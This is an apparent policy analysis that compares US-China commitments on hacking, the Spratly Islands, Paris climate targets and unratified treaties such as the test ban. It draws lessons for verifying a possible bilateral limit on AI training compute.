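The truces suggest that an AI agreement could be introduced in stages. Each government could put, say, a tenth of its declared AI chips under monitoring, then move on to the next tenth once inspectors had confirmed that the other had done the same. If one side stopped, the other would have lost little. This would fit the plan of Scher and colleagues, although their draft sets a faster schedule.

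Matched steps would work less well once the limits were in place, because a secret training run is harder to detect and undo than a new tariff. If the other side retaliated by training a larger model, it would start the race both had agreed to avoid.

A better threat would come from outside AI, such as cutting off rare earths or chips. But both governments already use these tools in ordinary trade disputes. If Washington had cut off chips over fentanyl or soybeans, it could not cut them off again over a forbidden training run, and a tariff dispute could easily spread to the AI agreement. After the H20 deal, Beijing might also expect to bargain its way out of any penalty. An AI agreement would need some penalties that the two governments promised to keep out of trade talks.

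The November rule also matters for inspection, because if Chinese companies can rent American chips in Malaysia, counting the chips in China will not show how much computing Chinese developers use. American companies could rent abroad too. Inspectors would need records of who uses large data centres in third countries, and those countries would have to agree to provide them.

Above all, the two governments would need to sign a single text. They did so in Geneva, but a loosely worded phrase about countermeasures caused a quarrel within three weeks. Since then they have mostly published separate accounts, including for the AI dialogue. This has done limited damage in trade, where a shortfall in soybean purchases does neither side much harm. But if the American account of an AI deal contained a limit on training and the Chinese account mentioned only "communication on risks", American inspectors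 would have no agreed limit to enforce.

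## Two Chinese promises of September 2015: the Spratly Islands and commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Xi Jinping stood beside President Barack Obama at the White House and made two promises. He promised that China would not steal companies' secrets by hacking, and both governments published that commitment in identical words. His promise about the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs in the South China Sea, was a single spoken sentence. China had put guns on the islands within 15 months, but its commercial hacking fell and seems to have stayed low for a year or two. Because the same leader made both promises on the same day, a change of government can't explain why the results differed.

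### What Xi said and what the governments wrote

According to the White House fact sheet, the two countries agreed that neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, set up a hotline, and hold high-level meetings twice a year to review how well this was working. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the same text in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

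The agreement covers theft for the benefit of companies but not ordinary spying. Earlier that year, hackers whom American officials linked to China had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the agreement would not have forbidden that. Washington said it never hacked for commercial gain, so by its own account it gave up nothing. The Congressional Research Service judged in *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015) that China appeared to be accepting the American distinction between the two kinds of spying for the first time.

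Speaking through an interpreter, Xi said that China's construction in the Spratly Islands did "not target or impact any country, and China does not intend to pursue militarization" (The American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). Neither government included this statement in its list of results. According to the Congressional Research Service, the remark surprised many American officials and its meaning was unclear.

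### What China built

By September 2015 China had piled sand onto seven reefs in the Spratlys, which several of its neighbours also claim. The new islands already had resident soldiers and two airfields that could take military aircraft (Paal 2016, *Obama Tests China's Xi on South China Sea*).

Much of the public evidence about what followed comes from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project at the Washington think tank CSIS that studies satellite images. In December 2016 AMTI found that China appeared to have put large anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands, probably along with rapid-fire weapons for shooting down cruise missiles. That autumn China also began building eight concrete shelters on each of the three largest islands, Fiery Cross, Mischief and Subi Reefs. Unnamed intelligence officials told Reuters that the shelters had retractable roofs, and AMTI thought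 these could let missile launchers fire from inside.

By May 2018 military aircraft had landed on all three large islands, and AMTI had seen jamming equipment on Mischief Reef. That month CNBC, citing American intelligence sources, reported that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the same three islands during exercises in April. Satellite images could not show whether the missiles stayed, because the shelters would hide them. By 2021 AMTI listed both kinds of missile among the weapons China had deployed to its large island bases, according to *China bolstering presence in South China Sea* (2021).

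China kept building from 2023 to 2025. It added two radar domes on Subi Reef and at least six antenna arrays, probably for jamming or surveillance, across the three large islands. It also built nine earth-walled positions on Mischief Reef that could hold rocket launchers or artillery. AMTI often found these positions empty or under tarpaulins, so what China has put in them is unknown.

### China's defence

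China qualified Xi's sentence the next month, when its foreign ministry spokesperson, Hua Chunying, said the islands had "a limited amount of necessary military facilities for defense purposes only". When a reporter asked how that fitted Xi's words, she replied, "I wonder how you understand the word 'militarize'", according to The Diplomat's *China Won't 'Militarize' the South China Sea* (2015). The Diplomat (2015) reported that a deputy foreign minister, Liu Zhenmin, said a month later that nobody should link military facilities with efforts to militarise the sea. After the guns appeared, the defence ministry compared them to a slingshot, which anyone might get if somebody was "flexing their muscles on your doorstep", according to China Daily's *Nansha military facilities are 'fair and legal'* (2016). In October 2017, when three islands had missile shelters, another Chinese official said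 China would "never seek militarization", according to Interaksyon's *'No militarization of South China Sea'* (2017).

The reference to muscles was aimed at the United States. Hua argued that military displays and drills by other countries had already militarised the sea. This is partly true, since the US Navy had operated there for decades and other claimants kept soldiers on their own islands. But the first American patrol close to one of the new islands came on 27 October 2015, after China had built them. By December 2016 the United States had carried out four such patrols, according to the Institute for Maritime and Ocean Affairs' *China defends its right to 'ready slingshot' in South China Sea*. These patrols lasted only hours, while the missile shelters are permanent, and China presumably planned them well before it began building them. Paal saw a security dilemma, in which each side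 considers its own moves defensive and the other's offensive. He noted that the United States had also gained access to five Philippine air bases in early 2016, one of them on the island nearest the Spratlys.

Xi's sentence left China several loopholes. "Does not intend" describes a present intention, which a government can change without having lied. Xi never defined "militarization", and he limited his remark to the Spratlys. When China sent missiles to the Paracel Islands, further north, in early 2016, many American critics said it had broken the promise. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S.: No Militarization of S. China Sea*, the White House then asked Xi to extend the promise to the whole South China Sea. That request amounted to admitting that the promise did not cover the Paracels.

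Greg Austin, a security scholar, defended a narrow reading of Xi's promise in The Diplomat's *Xi Jinping and Maritime Militarization* (2016). He argued that Xi could not have meant there would be no soldiers on China's Spratly outposts, because China had always stationed them there. Austin thought Xi more likely meant that China would not be the first to organise its forces there for a military confrontation. That reading allows for soldiers, radar and perhaps a few anti-aircraft guns. Anti-ship missiles that can hit vessels hundreds of kilometres away are much harder to reconcile with it, or with construction that does not "target or impact any country". In September 2020, the US State Department accused Xi of breaking the promise, according to The Washington Times (2020). The accusation is fair if Xi's words had their ordinary meaning, but nobody can prove it because there is no agreed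 text to check it against.

### The ruling of July 2016

The Philippines had begun a case against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China and the Philippines have ratified but the United States has not. On 12 July 2016 a tribunal of five arbitrators ruled unanimously, and largely in the Philippines' favour. According to *The South China Sea Arbitration* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2016), the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", which China draws around most of the sea. It also held that no island in the Spratlys could naturally support a settled community, so none gives its owner an exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which a coastal state controls fishing and drilling.

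Mischief Reef therefore lies in the Philippines' zone, and China had built an island there without permission. The tribunal also found that China had interfered with Philippine oil exploration, unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal, and severely damaged coral reefs. It did not decide which country owns the islands.

China refused to take part and declared the ruling "null and void". It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty, which the convention does not cover, that the two countries had agreed to negotiate, and that it had opted out of compulsory rulings on sea boundaries in 2006. The tribunal rejected each of these arguments. China's objection on boundaries was serious, but the convention lets the tribunal settle disputes over its own jurisdiction and makes its ruling binding. By rejecting the ruling, China therefore breached a treaty it had ratified,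 a clearer failure than anything it did about Xi's statement.

Xi's sentence also helped the Philippines win its case. The convention lets a state exclude military activities from compulsory rulings, and for that reason the tribunal declined to rule on a stand-off between Chinese ships and Philippine marines. But it ruled on the island-building, because China had said "at the highest level" that it would not militarise the Spratlys. If China had called the islands military bases, it would probably have kept their construction out of the case.

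China has since ignored most of the ruling. It let Filipino fishermen back to the waters around Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, after a new Philippine president set the ruling aside and sought better relations. It later restricted access again. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats near Second Thomas Shoal, which the tribunal had placed in the Philippines' zone. In September 2025 China declared a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal. It still occupies Mischief Reef, where it built the rocket positions after losing the case.

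### The American precedent

The United States treated the International Court of Justice much the same way in the 1980s. Nicaragua sued it in 1984 for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting the Contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government. American lawyers argued that the court had no jurisdiction, partly because Nicaragua had never properly accepted its authority. The court rejected this argument, and the United States withdrew from the case in January 1985. That October it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

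On 27 June 1986 the court held that the United States had broken international law by arming and training the Contras and mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed Nicaragua reparations. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In October President Ronald Reagan signed a law giving the Contras another $100 million. The United States never paid reparations, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

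The two refusals differ in that the United States contested the court's jurisdiction before leaving the case, while China never appeared. China has stayed in the convention, but the United States withdrew from the court's general authority. Each kept the policy the judges had condemned and suffered mainly in reputation. An AI agreement that relied on a court to settle disputes over secret training would probably fare no better with either government.

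### How far the hacking fell

The best public figures on the hacking promise come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It counted 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 to mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. Of these, 182 hit American networks. Intrusions by such groups had fallen by 90% in two years, according to *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report published by Fortune. In the same report, American government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

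But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes. Xi was centralising the military's hacking units and punishing officers who used state resources for themselves, which would have reduced freelance theft. In 2013, FireEye's subsidiary Mandiant had publicly traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit, and in May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five of the unit's officers. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, gave weight to the exposure and the indictments, according to NDTV, though he had an interest in that view because his company had exposed the unit.

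In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers and on companies that benefited from their thefts, and by September newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese firms. The steepest fall in intrusions came that summer, before Xi's visit. FireEye thought China might have wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip, but the timing also fits a response to the sanctions threat. Either way, China cut its hacking before it promised to. The agreement may have helped to keep intrusions low afterwards, but FireEye's figures cannot separate its effect from those of the reforms and the threat.

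The hacking never stopped entirely. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their targets included four companies in the semiconductor business, though FireEye saw no theft in those cases. One group used unchanged tools against chemical companies in three countries throughout the period. FireEye also saw only part of the world's networks, and it could not tell from its data whether hackers had stopped or had become more careful.

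### The charge that China broke the deal

The two governments reaffirmed the promise in October 2017. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, had said publicly that China had gone well beyond the promise's limits. In December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking for China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence service, in a campaign that ran until 2018. Prosecutors said the men had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the hacking violated the 2015 commitment, and Britain and other allies made similar accusations. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated.

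There is strong evidence that Chinese hackers were stealing business information after 2015, but it is harder to establish whether each theft broke the promise, which covered only theft intended to help companies. FireEye had already warned that stolen navigation technology, for example, could serve an army or a manufacturer, and that investigators cannot tell which without seeing who uses the data. In judging the accusers, it also matters that Washington had started a trade war with China in 2018, partly over technology theft.

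By 2025 the promise had little visible effect. American officials worried most about Chinese intrusions into telephone networks and infrastructure such as power and water systems, which the 2015 text does not cover. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including employees of a private company that allegedly hacked for government clients. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. China denies sponsoring hacking, and in December 2024 its national cyber emergency centre accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology companies. As of late 2026 neither government appears to have formally renounced the agreement, but the twice-yearly meetings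 it promised lapsed years ago.

### Why one promise lasted longer

The hacking agreement described the forbidden act in terms both governments accepted. An American official who complained about a stolen design could point to the sentence the theft violated. The Spratly promise led straight to an argument over what its words meant. But precise wording can't be the whole explanation, since the text on hacking was just as precise in 2018.

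The threat behind the promise matters more. The United States had prepared sanctions over hacking that would have hurt Chinese companies, but had not yet used them, so China could avoid them by behaving better. In the South China Sea, Washington mainly sent patrols, which did China little harm and gave it an excuse to build more. It did not put trade restrictions on companies that had helped build the islands until August 2020, years after the main construction had finished. The threat over hacking faded after Trump imposed tariffs on much of China's trade in 2018, because Beijing then had less to gain from restraint.

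The Spratly promise was easier to check than the hacking promise. Anyone could buy a satellite photograph of the islands, and the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative published new gun positions within months, whereas investigators took years to trace an intrusion to a Chinese agency. The Spratly promise still failed first, because detecting the guns did not lead China to remove them.

China's own interests probably mattered most. Its leaders regard the islands as Chinese territory and the bases as protection for it, and each finished runway was a permanent gain. Commercial theft was useful, but Xi already wanted tighter control over the officers doing it, and China could continue to spy for military purposes, so it lost little by giving up part of the hacking in 2015. It had more to lose as American restrictions on technology grew and China tried harder to make its own chips. Two cases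 can't show how much each of these causes mattered.

### Which promise an AI pledge resembles

The AI pledges of 2026 look most like the Spratly promise. Like Xi's statement, the Shenzhen understanding that Bessent described, on keeping a human involved in any major military operation, is a spoken assurance with no agreed text. Either government could later dispute what "major" or "involved" meant. A government that delegated most decisions to software and kept one officer to press a button could claim to have kept its word.

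The training limit that Scher and colleagues propose would be better drafted than the hacking agreement, because it does not depend on intent. But what China would have to give up is closer to what it gave up in the Spratly promise. Both governments regard advanced AI as important to their security, and a finished model, like a finished runway, stays useful after other countries condemn it. Satellites can find a data centre, as they can a missile shelter, but cannot show what is happening inside. Detecting a breach would achieve little unless the other side had a response ready that would hurt the violator. An AI limit would have one advantage over the Spratly promise, because the United States would be giving up the same thing as China.

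Hacking would also threaten an AI agreement directly. If both countries stopped training larger models, stealing the weights of an existing model (the numbers that store what it has learned) would be among the quickest ways to get ahead. The 2015 text would forbid China's intelligence services from stealing weights for a Chinese company but not for the Chinese army, although both could use the same file. An AI agreement would have to ban the theft of weights for any purpose. It could not ban all spying on AI developers, because Scher and colleagues count on espionage to help find hidden chips. A government that caught a foreign hacker inside a laboratory's network might therefore not know whether the hacker was looking for weights or for evidence of hidden chips.

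## American and Chinese climate pledges under the Paris Agreement

Less than three months after Xi and Obama met at the White House, both countries joined nearly 200 others in adopting the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country sets its own target. China has beaten several of its targets, some by years. The United States missed its target for 2025 and has left the agreement twice. This makes China look like a much more reliable partner, but it mostly chose targets it expected to meet, and when one proved hard to meet, it changed how it measured the result.

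### What the agreement requires

The Paris Agreement was adopted under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. It requires every party to submit a new national target every five years, take measures at home "with the aim of achieving" the target, and report regularly on its emissions and progress. No article obliges a party to reach its target. A committee reviews compliance, but it must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

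In July 2025 the International Court of Justice interpreted these duties in an advisory opinion. It held that submitting a target is an obligation of result, so a state that submits nothing breaks the agreement. Reaching the target is an obligation of conduct, so a state must make its best efforts but does not break the agreement merely by falling short. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, had already interpreted the duties to cut emissions as binding obligations of conduct.

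The ICJ judges found that governments have less freedom over the size of their targets than many had claimed. Each target must be more demanding than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". But the judges set no figures, and the opinion is not binding, as Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) points out.

### Two American exits, and a third on the way

President Obama brought the United States into the agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. A country's withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice, and it can rejoin in 30 days. Trump's first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and Biden brought the country back on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. Trump gave notice again a week after returning to office, and the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to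 the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

Trump argues that the agreement hurts American industry while China keeps polluting. China's target allowed its emissions to rise, but the United States also chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it. Leaving the agreement lets a new president avoid the legal question of whether he can weaken an inherited target, since the agreement mentions changing a target only to make it more ambitious.

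The United States is also leaving the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. It is one of 66 international organisations and treaties that Trump ordered the country to leave in January 2026, according to WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026). The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, in 1992, and is the first country to announce that it will leave, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. It remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Leaving the convention will make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, which only parties to the convention can join. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives attended the UN climate conference in Türkiye in November to press for renewed cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement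 Return at COP31* (2026), but the decision to rejoin belongs to the president.

### American targets and results

The Obama administration promised to cut net emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. Gaffney and King (2026), in *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, put the actual cut at 18%. Emissions rose 2.4% that year. Gaffney and King attributed the rise to a cold winter, growing demand for electricity, and expensive natural gas, which led power companies to burn more coal. They found that the second Trump administration's policies had not yet had a meaningful effect. The shortfall had built up over a decade. For example, Obama's main rule for power plants never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and the first Trump administration repealed it.

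Trump's policies matter more for the later targets. Biden pledged to cut emissions from 2005 levels by 50–52% by 2030 and, a month before he left office, by 61–66% by 2035. *Taking Stock 2026* (Kolus, King et al., 2026) projects a cut of 26–29% by 2030. On that path, the United States would reach its 2025 target about five years late and miss its 2030 target by more than 20 percentage points.

Within a year, Rhodium lowered its forecast of the cut in American emissions by 2035 from 38–56% to 26–35%, largely because Congress had reduced tax credits for clean energy and the administration was repealing climate rules. Even the earlier forecast fell short of Biden's target of 61–66%, which therefore depended on further policies that had not been enacted. He announced the target after his party had lost the election. According to *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*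 (Harlan, 2026), the UN's yearly emissions report, published in October 2026, attributed increased odds of greater warming to the American "abandonment" of this pledge.

The clearest American breach is the failure to file an emissions inventory in 2025. The convention requires developed countries to file one by 15 April each year, and the International Court of Justice classed producing inventories as an obligation of result. The United States had met the deadline for nearly three decades, including during Trump's first term, according to E&E News' *Trump admin silent as UN deadline passes for reporting GHG emissions*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already completed the 2025 submission, and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained it through a freedom of information request and published it, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse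 gas emissions report*.

By April 2026 the agency appeared not to have started on the next inventory, according to Lyon's post for the same group, *The University of Maryland steps up* (2026). University researchers have compiled an unofficial substitute, *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States* (Desai, Camobreco and colleagues, 2026), which puts net emissions in 2024 at about 5.3 billion tonnes, 0.2% more than in 2023.

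The timing makes the lapse in reporting worse. In April 2025 the United States was still a party to both treaties. It was in the one-year notice period for leaving the Paris Agreement and had not given notice that it would leave the convention.

### China's early successes

China has mostly promised to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of economic output. A country whose economy grows quickly can meet such a target while its emissions rise. In 2009 China promised to reduce its carbon intensity to 40–45% below the 2005 level by 2020. According to its government, the reduction exceeded 45% by 2017 and was about 48% in 2020.

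In December 2020 Xi promised at least 1.2 billion kilowatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030. China reached that in July 2024, more than five years early, and its energy administration announced in October 2026 that the total had passed 2 billion. No other country has built so much so quickly. But grids cannot always use all the power this capacity can produce. Lauri Myllyvirta, lead analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, an independent research group, reported in *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* (2026) that emissions rose by 2% in the first quarter of 2026 after more wind and solar power went to waste.

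### The target China missed, and the new measure

In its five-year plan for 2021–25, the Chinese government set a target of cutting carbon intensity by 18%. This was a domestic target, but it was meant to put China on course for its Paris pledge to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% from 2005 to 2030. China's economic growth during and after the pandemic relied heavily on energy-intensive industry. In September 2025 China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, acknowledged that the intensity targets had become "more challenging".

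In March 2026 the government reported a cut of 17.7%, but the official yearly figures added up to only 12.4%, according to Myllyvirta (2026) in *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*. The government had changed what it counted, and the statistics bureau said the measure now covered industrial processes as well as energy, according to Energy Connects' *China Sets Cautious Climate Target as Carbon Deadline Looms*. This added cement, whose production had fallen by 30% as construction slumped. Myllyvirta infers that the government also dropped fossil fuels used as raw material for chemicals, a use that had grown quickly.

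Chinese emissions rose by 14% from 2020 to 2025 under the old measure and by 7% under the new one. The difference is about 730 million tonnes a year, as much as Germany emits. Myllyvirta tried to reproduce the new figure from published data on fuel, cement, metals and plastics, but could explain only about half the difference. He concludes that the government either leaves out some emissions or fails to detect them.

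Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, published a more favorable reading. It treats the wider boundary as an improvement because it covers the growing emissions from turning coal into chemicals, though the timing makes the 2021–25 result look better. This argument has some merit, and the UN rules let China define its own measure. But changing the measure after the fact is hard to defend, especially since China had described the old one to the UN in 2024. Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses governments' climate policies, counts the target as missed in *REACTION*. Even the official figure falls slightly short of 18%.

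The change also loosens the Paris pledge. Myllyvirta calculates that China can now reach its 65% target for 2030 even if its emissions rise from 2025, whereas under the old measure they would have had to fall.

### How far to trust the data

China publishes figures on coal, oil and gas within about two months of the end of a year, but detailed inventories take much longer, and the latest covers 2021. Until this year, outside analysts could closely reproduce the official intensity figures by multiplying fuel use by standard emission factors. Because they used the government's own fuel data, this shows that the figures were consistent but not that they were right. In 2015 the statistics bureau revised its past figures for coal use upward, by as much as 17% for some years.

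Outside estimates therefore show a trend over several years more reliably than a small change in a single year. They can still detect a change of definition, because China continues to publish the underlying fuel and production figures.

### A peak, perhaps

China has promised that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030. *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026) reports that they have been flat or falling since March 2024. They fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 0.5% over the year so far. Some causes look lasting. Solar, wind and nuclear output grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand, and two thirds of new passenger cars sold in September were electric. Other causes may be temporary, such as the oil shortage caused by the war in Iran and China's economic slowdown. China is also still building coal plants at a near-record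 rate. Emissions have probably peaked or come close, but a large economic stimulus could still push them to a new high.

China's plan for 2026–30 leaves room for emissions to grow. It sets no absolute cap on emissions, according to Carbon Brief, and aims to cut carbon intensity by 17%. Climate Action Tracker estimates that this would let emissions grow by roughly 3% if the economy grew by 4.5% a year. Each plan since 2011 has set a carbon intensity target of 17% or 18%, according to the Center for Global Sustainability (2026). China has also softened a promise about coal. In 2021 Xi said that China would phase down coal consumption between 2026 and 2030, but the new plan only aims for consumption to peak in that period, according to ESG Today's *China Unveils Cautious 2030 Climate Goals*.

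In September 2025 Xi announced China's first target for an absolute cut in greenhouse gas emissions, to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. He called the new targets China's best efforts. He did not say when emissions would peak or at what level, so a higher peak would make the target easier to meet.

### Reliability or caution

China has kept its climate pledges much better than the United States has. But American emissions have fallen by 18% since 2005, while China's have roughly doubled. Emissions trends are not a fair measure of good faith either, since China was much poorer in 2005 and still emits considerably less per person. They do show that one can learn little from a record of met targets without knowing how hard the targets were.

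Most of China's targets were easy to meet. It reached two of them years early, which suggests that its planners promised what they already expected to happen. Researchers describe a related pattern, the selection effect, in which states tend to join agreements they already meant to keep. Only the 18% target for 2021–25 proved hard, because of later events. China missed it on the original measure, and the government then adopted a measure under which China came close to meeting it. One case is thin evidence, but none of the other targets tested whether China would keep a difficult pledge.

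China deserves credit for steadiness. It stayed in the agreement through both American exits and kept expanding clean energy, though it could have used those exits as an excuse to slow down. Self-interest made this easier, because solar panels, batteries and electric cars are large Chinese industries and reduce the country's need for imported oil.

American presidents set targets closer than China's to what scientists wanted, but they lacked the laws to reach them. Biden's 2035 target was more a statement of what his party hoped to do if it returned to power than a forecast. A foreign government that took it as a promise by the United States would have been misled.

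### Reading an AI pledge

If governments set their own AI limits, as they set their own climate targets under Paris, each pledge would have to be compared with what the country would have done anyway. China could promise never to train a model with more than 10^28 FLOP, thousands of times the computation Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, and keep that promise for some time without changing any company's plans. Several years of such compliance would not be evidence that Beijing would accept a limit that constrained its developers. The limit Scher and colleagues propose would test that, because developers in both countries have already exceeded it.

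For an ambitious American pledge, the check would instead be whether Congress had passed the laws to carry it out and whether both parties supported them, because legislation backed by only one party is not enough. Congress passed the main clean energy tax credits in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and Republicans cut them back in 2025.

The definition of what computation counts would matter as much as the limit itself. Developers now use a great deal of computation outside the main training run, for example to generate training data or refine a model afterwards. If each government could decide which of this to count, it could nominally keep to its limit while its models grew, and companies would move work into the uncounted categories. Both governments should therefore have to agree to any change in the definition, and changes should apply only to future years. They should also exchange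 the underlying records of chips and computing time, not just a statement that they had stayed under the limit. Analysts noticed the change in China's carbon measure because they could still see the fuel figures.

An AI agreement would need an automatic consequence for missed reports. The United States faced no consequence when it stopped filing its greenhouse gas inventories, though researchers could rebuild most of the figures from other sources. Outsiders could not do the same for AI training runs. The agreement could treat a late report as grounds for an immediate inspection, including during the notice period before a country's withdrawal takes effect.

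China stayed in the Paris Agreement after the American withdrawals, but it would probably not stay in an AI agreement if the United States left. Clean energy was worth building whatever the United States did, but a country benefits from limiting its AI mainly if its rival does the same.

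## Treaties the United States signs but does not ratify

President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, where he would almost certainly have lost. Presidents have signed several other major treaties that the Senate never approved. The most instructive one for AI is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which China has not ratified either. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020, and nobody could send inspectors to check because the treaty has never taken effect.

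### Which treaties are waiting

| Treaty | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Signed 1977, not ratified | Ratified 2001 |
| Convention on discrimination against women | Signed 1980, not ratified | Ratified 1980 |
| Convention on the Law of the Sea | Never signed; signed a 1994 agreement amending it | Ratified 1996 |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed 1995, not ratified | Ratified 1992 |
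| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed 1996; Senate rejected it in 1999 | Signed 1996, not ratified |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | Signed 1998, not ratified | Joined 2002 |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, not ratified |

The law of the sea is an odd case because the United States never signed the main convention. President Reagan objected in 1982 to its rules on mining the deep seabed, but announced the next year that the country would follow most of the rest. Governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, and President Clinton signed the new rules and sent them to the Senate with the convention. The Foreign Relations Committee approved both in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to block ratification.

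The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A few months before governments finished negotiating it, the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 to oppose any climate treaty that exempted developing countries. The final text exempted them, including China, but the Clinton administration signed it anyway and never sent it to the Senate. China could join without having to cut its emissions.

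China signed the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights 28 years ago but has not ratified it. The covenant protects free speech, fair trials and the right to form associations, which would be hard to reconcile with how the Communist Party governs. Chinese officials have said for years that they are preparing the country's laws for ratification. No opposition party can block a treaty in China, so the delay reflects the leadership's own choice. In the United States, an unratified treaty often means that a president wanted it but too many senators did not. The United States ratified the covenant, but with reservations that spared it most changes to its own laws.

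### Why the Senate does not act

The two-thirds rule requires 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. Senate leaders rarely call a vote they expect to lose. The Senate has voted down only 22 treaties in American history, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, and many more have waited without a vote.

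A single senator can also delay a treaty for years. The Senate handles most routine business by unanimous consent, and a senator can place a "hold" to signal that he or she will object. The leadership must then spend days of debate on the matter or drop it. Senator Rand Paul used holds to keep several tax treaties from a vote for most of the 2010s. In 2019 the leadership called votes on four of them, and all four passed by large majorities.

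Many Republican senators also distrust international bodies. In December 2012 the Senate rejected a convention on the rights of disabled people by 61 votes to 38, five short of what it needed, although American law already met most of its requirements. Opponents feared that a UN committee, which could only have made recommendations, would interfere with parents who teach their children at home. Inspectors with a right to enter American data centres would alarm the same senators much more. Still, the Senate consented in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors.

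### Following the rules without joining

The United States often follows the rules of a treaty it has not ratified. Its navy treats the navigation rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as binding on every country and cites them when it patrols the South China Sea. China ratified the convention but rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling against it, so on some points the United States has followed the convention better than China has.

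A government that follows rules voluntarily can stop when they become inconvenient. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining the seabed in international waters under a 1980 American law. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, an international authority issues such licences, and China objected that the order violated international law.

The closest precedent for an AI limit is SALT II, a 1979 treaty that capped American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The Senate never voted on it, partly because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Each government said it would respect the caps as long as the other did, and both largely did so until 1986, when Reagan abandoned them, citing Soviet violations. An unratified limit between rivals can therefore last several years, but SALT II depended on each president's willingness to continue it.

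### A test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators understood the ban to cover any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, so laboratories may still run "subcritical" experiments, which do not. The United States and China both signed the treaty on 24 September 1996. In October 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected.

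The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. China says it firmly supports the treaty. Many analysts think it is waiting for the United States to ratify first.

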